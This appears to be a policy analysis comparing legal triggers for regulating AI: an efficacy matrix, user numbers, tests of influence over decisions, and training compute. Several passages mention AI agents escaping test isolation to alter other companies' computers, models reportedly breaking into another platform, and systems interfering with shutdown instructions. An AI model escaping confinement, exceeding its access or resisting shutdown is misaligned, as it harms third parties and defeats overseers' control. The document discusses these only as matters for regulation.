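Every score above the bottom level equals the sum of two numbers: 1, 2 or 3 for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact, and 0, 1 or 2 for a simulated, mediated or physical environment. Moving up one level of impact therefore raises the score as much as moving to the next kind of environment. An agent with comprehensive impact on a simulated environment scores E.3, as does an agent with constrained impact on a physical one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that these relative weights may need adjusting for particular uses.

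They score four real systems. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets E.1 because it can affect only the game and cannot change its rules. ChatGPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 chatbot, gets E.2 because it can influence what people think and decide but cannot act without them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which they assess with tools such as web browser control, gets E.3. A Waymo self-driving car gets E.4 because it acts directly on the physical world and its effects are often irreversible.

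These scores are meant to guide how strict safeguards should be. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that agents confined to simulations may need only basic controls, while systems at E.5, such as those with comprehensive control of critical infrastructure, warrant the most rigorous oversight. They also want regulators to reassess an agent for each deployment, because new tools can change its score. Under a scheme like this, regulators could have noticed System C's bank connection in June.

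### Placing Systems A to D

The matrix gives none of the four imaginary systems a single clear score.

| System | Environment | Likely score | Source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, credit scorer | Mediated | E.2 or E.3 | It can only display a number, but that number can decide whether someone gets a loan |
| B, chat-only frontier model | Mediated | E.2 or E.3 | ChatGPT-3.5 scored E.2, but System B is far more capable |
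| C, invoice agent | No good fit | E.3 or E.4 | It pays people without a human intermediary or a physical object |
| D, agents under test | Simulated, while the isolation holds | E.2 or E.3 | The score would rise if the agents reached outside computers |

It is unclear how to classify System A because the definitions use the word "or". Impact is minor if an agent has few actions or if its actions have little effect, and intermediate if it has many actions or powerful ones. System A has one action with a powerful effect, so it meets both definitions. Many other narrow systems that inform important decisions will also meet both.

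The matrix doesn't specify whether to score System D by the influence its agents are permitted or by the influence they could attain. Scored by permitted influence, the agents belong in the simulated row, where basic controls may be enough. But if attainable influence counts, they belong there only if the isolation works. Agents that broke out and made substantial changes to other companies' computers would score E.4, provided that live computers count as physical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention the concern that highly capable agents may escape confinement. A regulator who relied on the developer's description of the test environment would overlook the main risk, which is that the agents escape it.

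### Live software and influence through people

System C fits none of the three environments, because it moves money without a human intermediary or a tangible object, and the firm cannot reset its bank account after a mistaken payment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel face the same problem in classifying Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe it as acting mainly through a mediated environment, with some capacity to shape the world "more directly" by sending commands to other programs. If a regulator followed that precedent, System C would score E.3.

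E.3 seems too low for System C. Before naming the three categories, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that environments differ in whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them, and what they mean for other actors. A payment persists, can be hard to reverse, and leaves one party with less money. By those criteria, a live payment system belongs with the physical world, which would put System C at E.4. A regulator could fix this fairly simply by scoring persistence and reversibility directly, or by adding a row for live software. Until someone does, the matrix is least reliable for the kind of agent that businesses are now connecting to their accounts.

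The ranking of human influence is harder to fix. At every level above observation, an agent that works through people scores one point less than an agent that handles objects. A robot vacuum cleaner has a minor impact on a physical environment, so read literally, the matrix gives it E.3, a higher score than ChatGPT-3.5's E.2. Few regulators would want to supervise a vacuum cleaner more closely than a chatbot that answers medical questions.

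A system that works through a person scores lower because that person can refuse. A sceptical doctor, for example, may catch a wrong diagnosis before it does any damage. But this protection depends on how independent the person is. System A's loan officer almost never departs from the program's score, so the human step removes very little of the program's influence. Whether persuasion should count as influence at all is a separate dispute, but a scale that includes it needs to account for how often people resist.

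Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the matrix's judgments apply only in advance and "in the manner of heuristics", and that a more precise assessment would need analysis of the sector in which a system operates. They describe efficacy as a "loose proxy" for an agent's causal power, suggest adding speed, scale and reversibility, and call for standard tests. In a footnote, they mention a mathematical quantity called empowerment as one possible way to quantify the levels.

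With those caveats, the matrix could help a regulator decide which agents to examine first, but it is not yet good enough to decide who breaks the law. If a statute imposed heavy duties from E.3 upwards, two competent inspectors could disagree about whether Systems A, B and D were covered. A statute that named particular effects, such as making payments above a fixed amount without approval, would be easier to apply, but it would miss effects that its drafters had not listed.

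### User numbers as a measure of influence

Scale is the most important omission from the matrix. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that building agents into services with hundreds of millions of users leads to "dramatic spikes in efficacy", but the matrix gives a chatbot the same score whether it has ten users or ten million. Two EU laws treat the number of users as important in its own right.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. That is about a tenth of the EU's population, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox moved into EU regulatory section*. User numbers don't measure how strongly a service affects each person, but small effects on many users can add up. If a search service with 45 million users gave the wrong date for an election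 and misled one user in a thousand, it would mislead 45,000 people.

The EU has applied this threshold to an AI service. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections, public security, minors and users' mental well-being, among others. Many of these harms arise from what people read and believe, so the EU is treating influence through people as a reason for strict duties, although the efficacy matrix ranks such influence below physical influence.

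The designation depended on more than the number of users, because the Digital Services Act applies its threshold only to certain kinds of service. The Commission therefore had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was. Before the decision, Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cited a Commission source who said that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can direct a user to a website. The source added that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is. Two chatbots with equal reach could therefore be classified differently under the Act.

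It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report 159.1 million search users in the EU, but these are only part of ChatGPT's user base, and many conversations involve no web search. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but regard the question as open. If that argument fails, the EU will have regulated the search function because of its reach, while the way most people use ChatGPT will be less clearly covered.

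The AI Act uses reach differently, as one factor in deciding which general-purpose models face the heavier duties for "systemic risk". A model can face these duties if it passes the compute threshold, but the Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria it should consider, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of registered end users and whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Act presumes such an impact once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Recital 111 describes the decision as an overall assessment, so reaching 10,000 business users does not by itself bring in the heavier duties.

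Annex XIII also lists a model's autonomy and the tools it has access to, and the European Commission says in its guidance on agents that these factors "can be decisive" in a designation. This partly answers the complaint that the Act ignores tools. However, the Annex XIII criteria remain largely untested, and there seems to be no public case in which the Commission has designated a model because of its business users or its tools. The 45-million threshold, by contrast, has changed the legal position of an AI service.

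User numbers are more practical than most measures of influence because companies already count their users and can report the total before any harm occurs. They are a reasonable proxy for the influence of System B, which comes from its many readers, but a poor one for that of System C, which serves a single business and could empty its bank account. The model inside System C might have 10,000 other business customers, but designating it on that ground would put duties on the model's developer, not on the firm that connected the model to the bank.

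## Tests based on influence over a decision

System A, the bank's credit scorer, only displays a number, but that number can determine whether an applicant gets a loan. Supporters of a decision trigger would base legal duties on how much a system's output influences a decision that matters to someone, such as a decision about credit, work or medical care, regardless of what else the system could change.

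### The case for a decision test

A regulator who applies a decision test knows in advance which interests are at stake. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions lists seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. The regulator doesn't have to decide whether a bank payment is more consequential than a robot's movement, as they would with an efficacy score.

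The affected person is also identifiable, so the law can give them specific rights. A Colorado company that turns someone down with a system's help will have to explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The person will also be able to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. It is hard to see what equivalent rights the law could give people when a system slightly changes what millions of them believe.

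Companies and courts have some experience with such rules. US lenders already send refusal notices under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Colorado accepts them if they contain what its own law requires. EU data protection law has restricted automated decisions since 1995, although the EU's highest court did not interpret the current rule until 2023.

A decision test exempts low-stakes uses. Colorado's law excludes routine scheduling, classroom personalisation and customer service triage, provided they do not materially influence someone's access to a listed service. A decision test can also avoid disputes over which techniques count as AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to "automated processing", so a bank cannot avoid it by arguing that logistic regression is too simple to be AI.

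In principle, a system's influence over decisions can be measured by counting the outcomes that would have been different without it. Suppose a loan officer would refuse 200 of 1,000 applicants on her own. With System A she also refuses 200, but only 120 of them are the same people. The system has changed the outcome for 160 applicants: 80 lost a loan they would have received, and 80 gained one. The refusal rate is 20% in both cases, so comparing refusal rates would not show these changes.

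None of the laws below requires that calculation. A bank could estimate the number only by having officers decide some applications without seeing the score. Legislators have instead described the output's role in the decision, and their wording varies a good deal.

### "Solely" automated decisions and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents.

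Read literally, "solely" would exempt System A, because a loan officer makes the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that reading much harder to defend in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

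The CJEU held that producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. Its reasoning had three steps:

- "Decision" is a broad term that can include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, so the decision was based solely on automated processing.
- The score significantly affected the applicant, because the German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

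The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its method, and the bank generally would not know the method and so could not explain it.

After the judgment, the word "solely" excludes very little once a score counts as the decision, because nearly every computer-generated score is produced by automated processing alone. Whether the rule applies then depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score. The CJEU set no percentage, and "almost all cases" is the only indication of how much reliance is enough.

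System A probably falls under Article 22, although the judgment does not settle the point. Its loan officer almost never departs from the score, so System A resembles the SCHUFA case in how heavily the decision relies on the score. But SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, while the bank that uses System A both calculates the score and decides on the loan. The bank could argue that this leaves no gap in protection, since it knows its own weights and can explain them to the applicant. The distinction is reasonable, but most of the CJEU's reasoning does not depend on it. An applicant is no better off because the score came from inside the bank, and if such scores were exempt, a bank could avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the program displayed.

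If it does, the bank would be acting lawfully only if one of the three exceptions applied. If it relied on contract or consent, it would also have to let applicants contest the result and have a person intervene. In SCHUFA's own case, the CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception, according to the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

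Cases under these rules can involve small sums. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later CJEU case that began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. She had failed an automated credit check even though her credit score was good.

California's Senate Bill 903, which the legislature sent to the governor in 2026, distinguishes between scoring and deciding. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), the bill would let AI score a standard mental health questionnaire and pass the result to a licensed professional, but would not let it use the score to judge the patient's condition or how urgently the patient needed care. The SCHUFA case shows how this distinction can fail. If a busy clinic treated every patient above a certain score as urgent and told the rest to wait, the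 score would decide who was urgent, even if the bill classed it only as a score.

### "Materially influencing" in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses influence over a decision mainly as a way out of its high-risk rules. A system that its provider intends for a use listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness or recruiting staff, is high-risk by default. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, it escapes if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, it must meet at least one of four conditions:

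- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade the child would enter.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in it.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions an official will need.

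Most of these examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The draft is not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission reads the exemptions narrowly. A system that scores or ranks information for the decision-maker does more than a procedural task, and one that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for an assessment.

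The European Commission writes that human involvement has "no effect" on whether a system's purpose is one of the listed uses, and that a provider cannot get an exemption simply by requiring it. The human role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor.

System A cannot use any of the four exemptions, because under Article 6(3) they do not apply to systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as her reliability or economic situation, and credit scoring does this. So if System A counts as an AI system, it is high-risk no matter how much the loan officer relies on it.

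Suppose a second bank buys the same scorer, but its officers treat the score as a weak hint and often ignore it. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, only the first bank's score would count as a decision, whereas the AI Act treats the scorer as high-risk at both banks. The Act's approach is over-inclusive for the second bank, but it is easier for providers to apply, because a provider knows what it is selling the scorer for and can't know how closely each customer's staff will follow it.

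For many systems that assess individuals, then, the Act's test depends on purpose and profiling more than on influence. Some of the lines in the draft guidelines also have little to do with influence:

- **Pricing.** A separate system that sets interest rates is outside the credit category even if it uses a credit score, although a high enough rate can work as a refusal. Colorado's law covers prices that are likely to deny someone access in effect.
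- **Fraud.** A fraud detector is also outside it, even if a lender uses its output to assess creditworthiness. A fraud flag could lead a bank to reject an applicant immediately, which is about as much influence as an output can have. Colorado exempts fraud prevention as well.
- **Summaries.** A system that summarises a benefits interview can be exempt if the case handler was present and can check the summary, even though she will use it to decide the claim. A summary can sway a decision by what it leaves out, and this exemption relies on the handler noticing.

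The fraud exemption has decent reasons behind it, since banks need to stop fraud quickly and detailed explanations would help criminals. But these reasons concern the value of fighting fraud, not how much the system influences the decision.

The high-risk duties have not yet started. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. The European Commission gives both new dates in its draft.

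### Colorado, New York City and US federal agencies

Colorado's test depends on how a company uses a system. Under the definition that the Colorado General Assembly adopted, the system's output must be more than a trivial factor in a decision and must also affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

System A clearly meets this test. The loan officer's involvement would not exempt it, because Colorado treats human review as a remedy for the applicant. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the decision, look at the underlying evidence, and "not default to the system output", so System A's loan officer would have to change how she works to qualify.

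*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the US law firm DWT, noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law's start beyond January 2027. The state's attorney general will enforce the law. Until 2030, the office must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

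New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is narrower. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion, and requires a yearly bias audit, a public summary of the results, and notice to candidates. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

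*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (US Office of Management and Budget, 2025) requires federal agencies to have safeguards for the AI they use when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. It gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to put the minimum safeguards in place. "Principal" suggests a leading role, but "a" allows more than one principal basis, so an output could qualify without outweighing everything else.

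Suppose, for example, that an employer ranks job applicants by a total made up of an AI score (30 per cent), an interview (50 per cent), and a written test (20 per cent).

| Rule | Key words | Would the 30 per cent score trigger it? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Probably not, unless a low score nearly always ends an application | May 2018 |
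| New York City, Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" | No, because the interview counts for more, unless the score can overrule the rest | July 2023 |
| US federal agencies | "a principal basis" | Unclear | Safeguards due by April 2026 |
| Colorado | "materially influence" | Yes, because it is more than trivial and affects the ranking | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 6 | "materially influencing" | Yes, because recruitment is a listed use and scoring applicants is profiling | December 2027 |

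Colorado covers the same score that New York City exempts. An employer in New York whose tool counted for 45 per cent and whose interview counted for 40 could also avoid coverage by swapping the two weights, even though the tool would still have a large influence on who got the job.

### When companies judge their own system's influence

Local Law 144 offers the best evidence of how a decision test works in practice. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13.

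These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have concluded that their tools do not substantially assist or replace anyone's discretion. Employers make that judgment themselves and do not have to publish it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with a missing audit is violating the law or is not subject to it.

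In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Those cases were only potential, but the gap suggests that the city was missing violations.

New York's experience does not show that every decision test will fail, because the law's threshold is unusually easy to avoid and weak enforcement would undermine any trigger. But the decision test made enforcement harder, since it depended on how much weight managers gave to a score, and that information was inside the company. An inspector could much more easily check whether a model passed a compute threshold.

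The EU also lets providers judge whether an exemption applies. According to the European Commission, a provider that considers its system exempt must document why before selling it and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the reasoning, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. New York could have made its law much easier to enforce by requiring employers to file a short explanation when they decided a tool was out of scope. The EU's method still doesn't catch a provider that never admits its system has a listed use.

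### General agents without a fixed decision

Decision tests fit software built for one kind of decision. A general agent may draft a letter in the morning and screen job applicants in the afternoon. It is a clear example of the mismatch that Gardhouse and colleagues see between agents and a law that treats systems as fixed objects.

The European Commission's draft rule would classify a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes the listed uses. Providers of general agents would have to either meet the high-risk requirements or clearly give up those uses.

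Colorado also considers marketing and terms of use. A chatbot that gives consumers information is outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends it for important decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. Without such a policy, the main duties apply only when someone uses the chatbot to influence one of those decisions. Under the EU draft, by contrast, a provider of System B that advertised its chat product for every purpose could have a high-risk system even if nobody had yet asked it about a loan.

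Agents also split a decision into many small steps. One agent might collect job applications, another summarise them, and a third rank the summaries. The European Commission would assess the whole arrangement as one system if the steps together serve a listed purpose, so a provider could not exempt it piece by piece. This is sensible, but the draft is less clear about minor components. One paragraph can be read as denying the exemptions to any part of an agentic system, while another keeps them for procedural functions that are "genuinely separable". A document scanner that feeds a recruitment agent might therefore be exempt under one paragraph but not the other.

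Suppose the owner of System C, the invoice agent, needs a bookkeeper and tells the agent to read 200 applications and book interviews with the best ten. In doing so, the agent rules out 190 people. If the agent's provider clearly excluded recruitment from its intended uses, the owner may have changed the system's intended purpose, which would give the owner's small business the duties of a provider. It is uncertain whether one typed instruction is enough to change the intended purpose, and the European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on such changes.

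Colorado's test follows the agent's use more closely. As a user of the technology, the owner would owe applicants notice and an explanation, without taking on a manufacturer's duties. But she would have to give notice before the agent started screening, so she would need to recognise that screening is legally different from the work it did that morning.

An agent may also begin making important decisions without anyone asking it to. A phone company might tell an agent to reduce unpaid bills, and the agent might start refusing contracts to people it expects to pay late. Article 22 of the GDPR would probably apply, since no human decides and the refusals could affect people significantly. Classifying the agent under the AI Act would be harder, because even the rule on combined steps depends on an intended purpose. Neither the provider nor the phone company intended the agent to assess anyone's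 credit.

Other harms involve no decision about a person. If System C sent the firm's savings to a fraudster, nobody would have been refused credit, work or care. If the agents in System D escaped their test environment and altered other companies' computers, there would be no applicant to notify or refusal to reconsider. A law that relied only on a decision test would impose no duties in either case, however much the agents could change.

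## The case for training compute and developer size

Tests of a system's influence over an environment or a decision depend partly on facts that are known only once someone uses the system. Supporters of a compute threshold prefer a number that a developer can estimate before the model exists. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold applies duties to any model whose training compute exceeds a set figure.

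### Why count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of regulating AI by training compute, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the same conclusions. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model makes fewer prediction errors as its training compute grows. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. A more capable model could do more damage in malicious hands, and more people will rely on it.

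Abilities can also appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could hardly add or multiply until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped. If developers can't predict what the next and largest models will be able to do, regulators have a reason to look at those models first.

The practical advantages of using training compute are at least as important. A developer has to reserve thousands of chips for a large training run, so it knows in advance roughly how much compute the run will take. User numbers are unknown until release, and nobody can test a model's capabilities until training is under way. A developer might also train a model to do badly on a capability test, whereas cutting compute usually makes the model worse. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so an outsider could check a developer's compute figure without seeing how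 the model works.

A threshold also spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, more than most universities and start-ups can afford. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* mainly makes this argument, defending thresholds as a way to reduce the burden of regulation.

Heim and Koessler propose using training compute as a first filter. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results, rather than compute, would determine which safeguards it needs. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because it depends on three imperfect correlations: between compute and error, error and capability, and capability and risk. In their view, most AI rules, including those on discrimination in hiring, should not depend on compute at all.

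### How to count them

The usual estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, attributes the 6 to the operations needed per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

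Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, applies the formula to Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but about a third of the 10^26 that American laws use. Meta would have had to train the same model on roughly 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

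A regulator can check the answer from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of capacity, they would need about 64 days, a normal length for a large training run, to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by a factor of two at most. That difference is small when models' training compute varies by factors of thousands, but it could change the legal status of a model near the threshold.

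People also disagree about which compute to count. The AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and the generation of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent and many other firms may fine-tune the same model. Merged models are even harder to count. If a developer merges ten models that each took 10^25 operations to train, the total could be counted as 10^25 or 10^26. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component, but admit that a developer could exploit this to hide compute.

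### Laws and bills that use compute

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed this threshold. It then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can also try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

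Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Despite the name, this definition doesn't measure influence, and a model can meet it before it has any users. The Annex XIII criteria separately include actual reach.

American legislators have mostly combined compute with a test of the developer's size. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024 after asking whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses thresholds for compute and revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same thresholds.

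| Rule | Compute condition | Condition on the developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption | None | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the fullest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue, for the main duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
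| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Federal bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million worth of computing | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous year | Federal bill |

The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. A Democrat and a Republican introduced it in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's platform. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), though its Democratic sponsor wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

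The bill would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. A company would fall under the bill only if it operated such a system, offered it to others, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The department would have to update the definitions every year.

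Covered companies would have to keep the ability to cut off users or shut the system down, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The government could order a shutdown only after an incident, such as the system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, or unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The bill uses compute and revenue to decide which companies must prepare, and the system's behaviour to decide when the government may step in. This division is sensible because a company can't build a shutdown mechanism after it has lost control of the system.

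### Regulating the developer as a whole

The revenue conditions resemble Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the developer rather than its individual models. Their illustrative trigger of $1 billion a year in research spending would apply to a company regardless of how it trains its models.

Several risks depend more on the company than on any one model. They depend on how well it protects its models from theft, how its staff use unreleased models, and whether anyone would notice that two of its models are dangerous in combination. A company's spending also appears in its accounts and changes fairly slowly, while a new training method can quickly change how much compute a model needs. Ball was already sceptical of compute thresholds in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts them as a temporary way to get a few leading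 developers to report to the government, but not as a basis for rules that impose real costs.

Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion on a model and not yet sold anything would be outside the AI Kill Switch Act. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also takes spending into account, but its tier for large developers would exclude the same laboratory because it requires $50 million in revenue as well. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by placing some duties, such as incident reporting, on every developer above the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would avoid more of it.

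Rules based on developer size will not cover a small company that downloads a powerful model and removes its safeguards. They may cover the company that trained the model, but that company no longer controls the copy.

### Hooker's critique and the filter reply

The best-known objection comes from the computer scientist Sara Hooker. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and expects fixed thresholds to fail.

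Some small models support her case. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. Specialised scientific models often need far less compute than general language models. President Biden's 2023 executive order therefore set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute tracks risk in biology well enough for such a threshold to work, because data quality matters more there.

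Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the threshold's purpose. They argue that a crude proxy is acceptable if crossing the threshold leads mainly to notification and testing, since testing can then clear a harmless model. This is a good answer to the objection that thresholds catch too many models, but a weaker one to the objection that they miss dangerous ones, because nobody tests the models below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model, but only if it has some other reason to look at it.

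### Capability gained after training

Inference is the computation a model performs when someone uses it. More inference can often get better answers from the same model, whether the user lets it reason for longer or runs it many times and keeps the best result. This doesn't add to the model's training compute. Pistillo and colleagues report that many improvements made after the main training run are worth as much as five times more training compute, and some more than twenty times.

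Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, also weakens the link between training compute and ability. A distilled model can have much of the larger model's ability with a far lower compute count. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) still defend thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to select models for closer attention.

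Osogami thinks training compute is a reasonable guide to most existing language models but an inadequate one for agents that plan at length while running. An inference threshold would have its own problems:

- Researchers know much less about how capability grows with inference than with training.
- Many people can run copies of an agent at once, so no single run shows the total.
- An agent can save its results and use them later, which makes it unclear where one run ends.
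- An agent that keeps learning blurs the line between inference and training.

Osogami would instead limit how long an agent may act on its own, which is a form of autonomy trigger.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected improvements made after training to leave the ranking of models mostly intact, partly because some of these improvements work better on larger models. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that the correlation between the main training run and capability had weakened. They cited OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, and an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model after the main run. The two positions are compatible, because compute may still identify the leading developers while becoming a worse guide to what any particular model can do.

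### What falling costs do to a fixed threshold

Training a model with a given ability takes less compute as algorithms improve. Pistillo and colleagues cite research which found that better algorithms halve the compute needed every nine months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years.

The operations themselves also become cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a trend in which the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If both trends continued, the cost of training a model with a given ability would fall by about 70 per cent a year.

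A fixed threshold then misses some dangerous models, because more efficient training lets developers reach a given dangerous ability with less compute. It also covers a growing number of models, many of them no longer near the frontier, as chips become cheaper and developers train larger models. In 2025, Erben and colleagues forecast that there would be between 25 and 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP over the following year, depending on the date and the assumptions. They recommended raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

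A regulator can update a threshold to follow the frontier or to track a particular level of ability, but not both. Following the frontier requires raising the threshold, while continuing to catch every model that can, say, help someone carry out a serious cyberattack requires lowering it, which brings in more small developers each time. Heim and Koessler add that society may learn to defend itself against an ability, which would be a reason to lower the threshold more slowly than algorithms improve.

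The laws differ in how their thresholds can change. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. The FRONTIER Act would require the regulator to consider more efficient algorithms, but would let it only raise the thresholds. Under the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million test, the amount of compute needed to qualify would rise automatically as computing got cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If prices kept falling at the rate they cite and the department did not change the definition, a model would need about 2.8 × 10^26 operations to qualify two years later, even if better algorithms had made models of that size much more capable.

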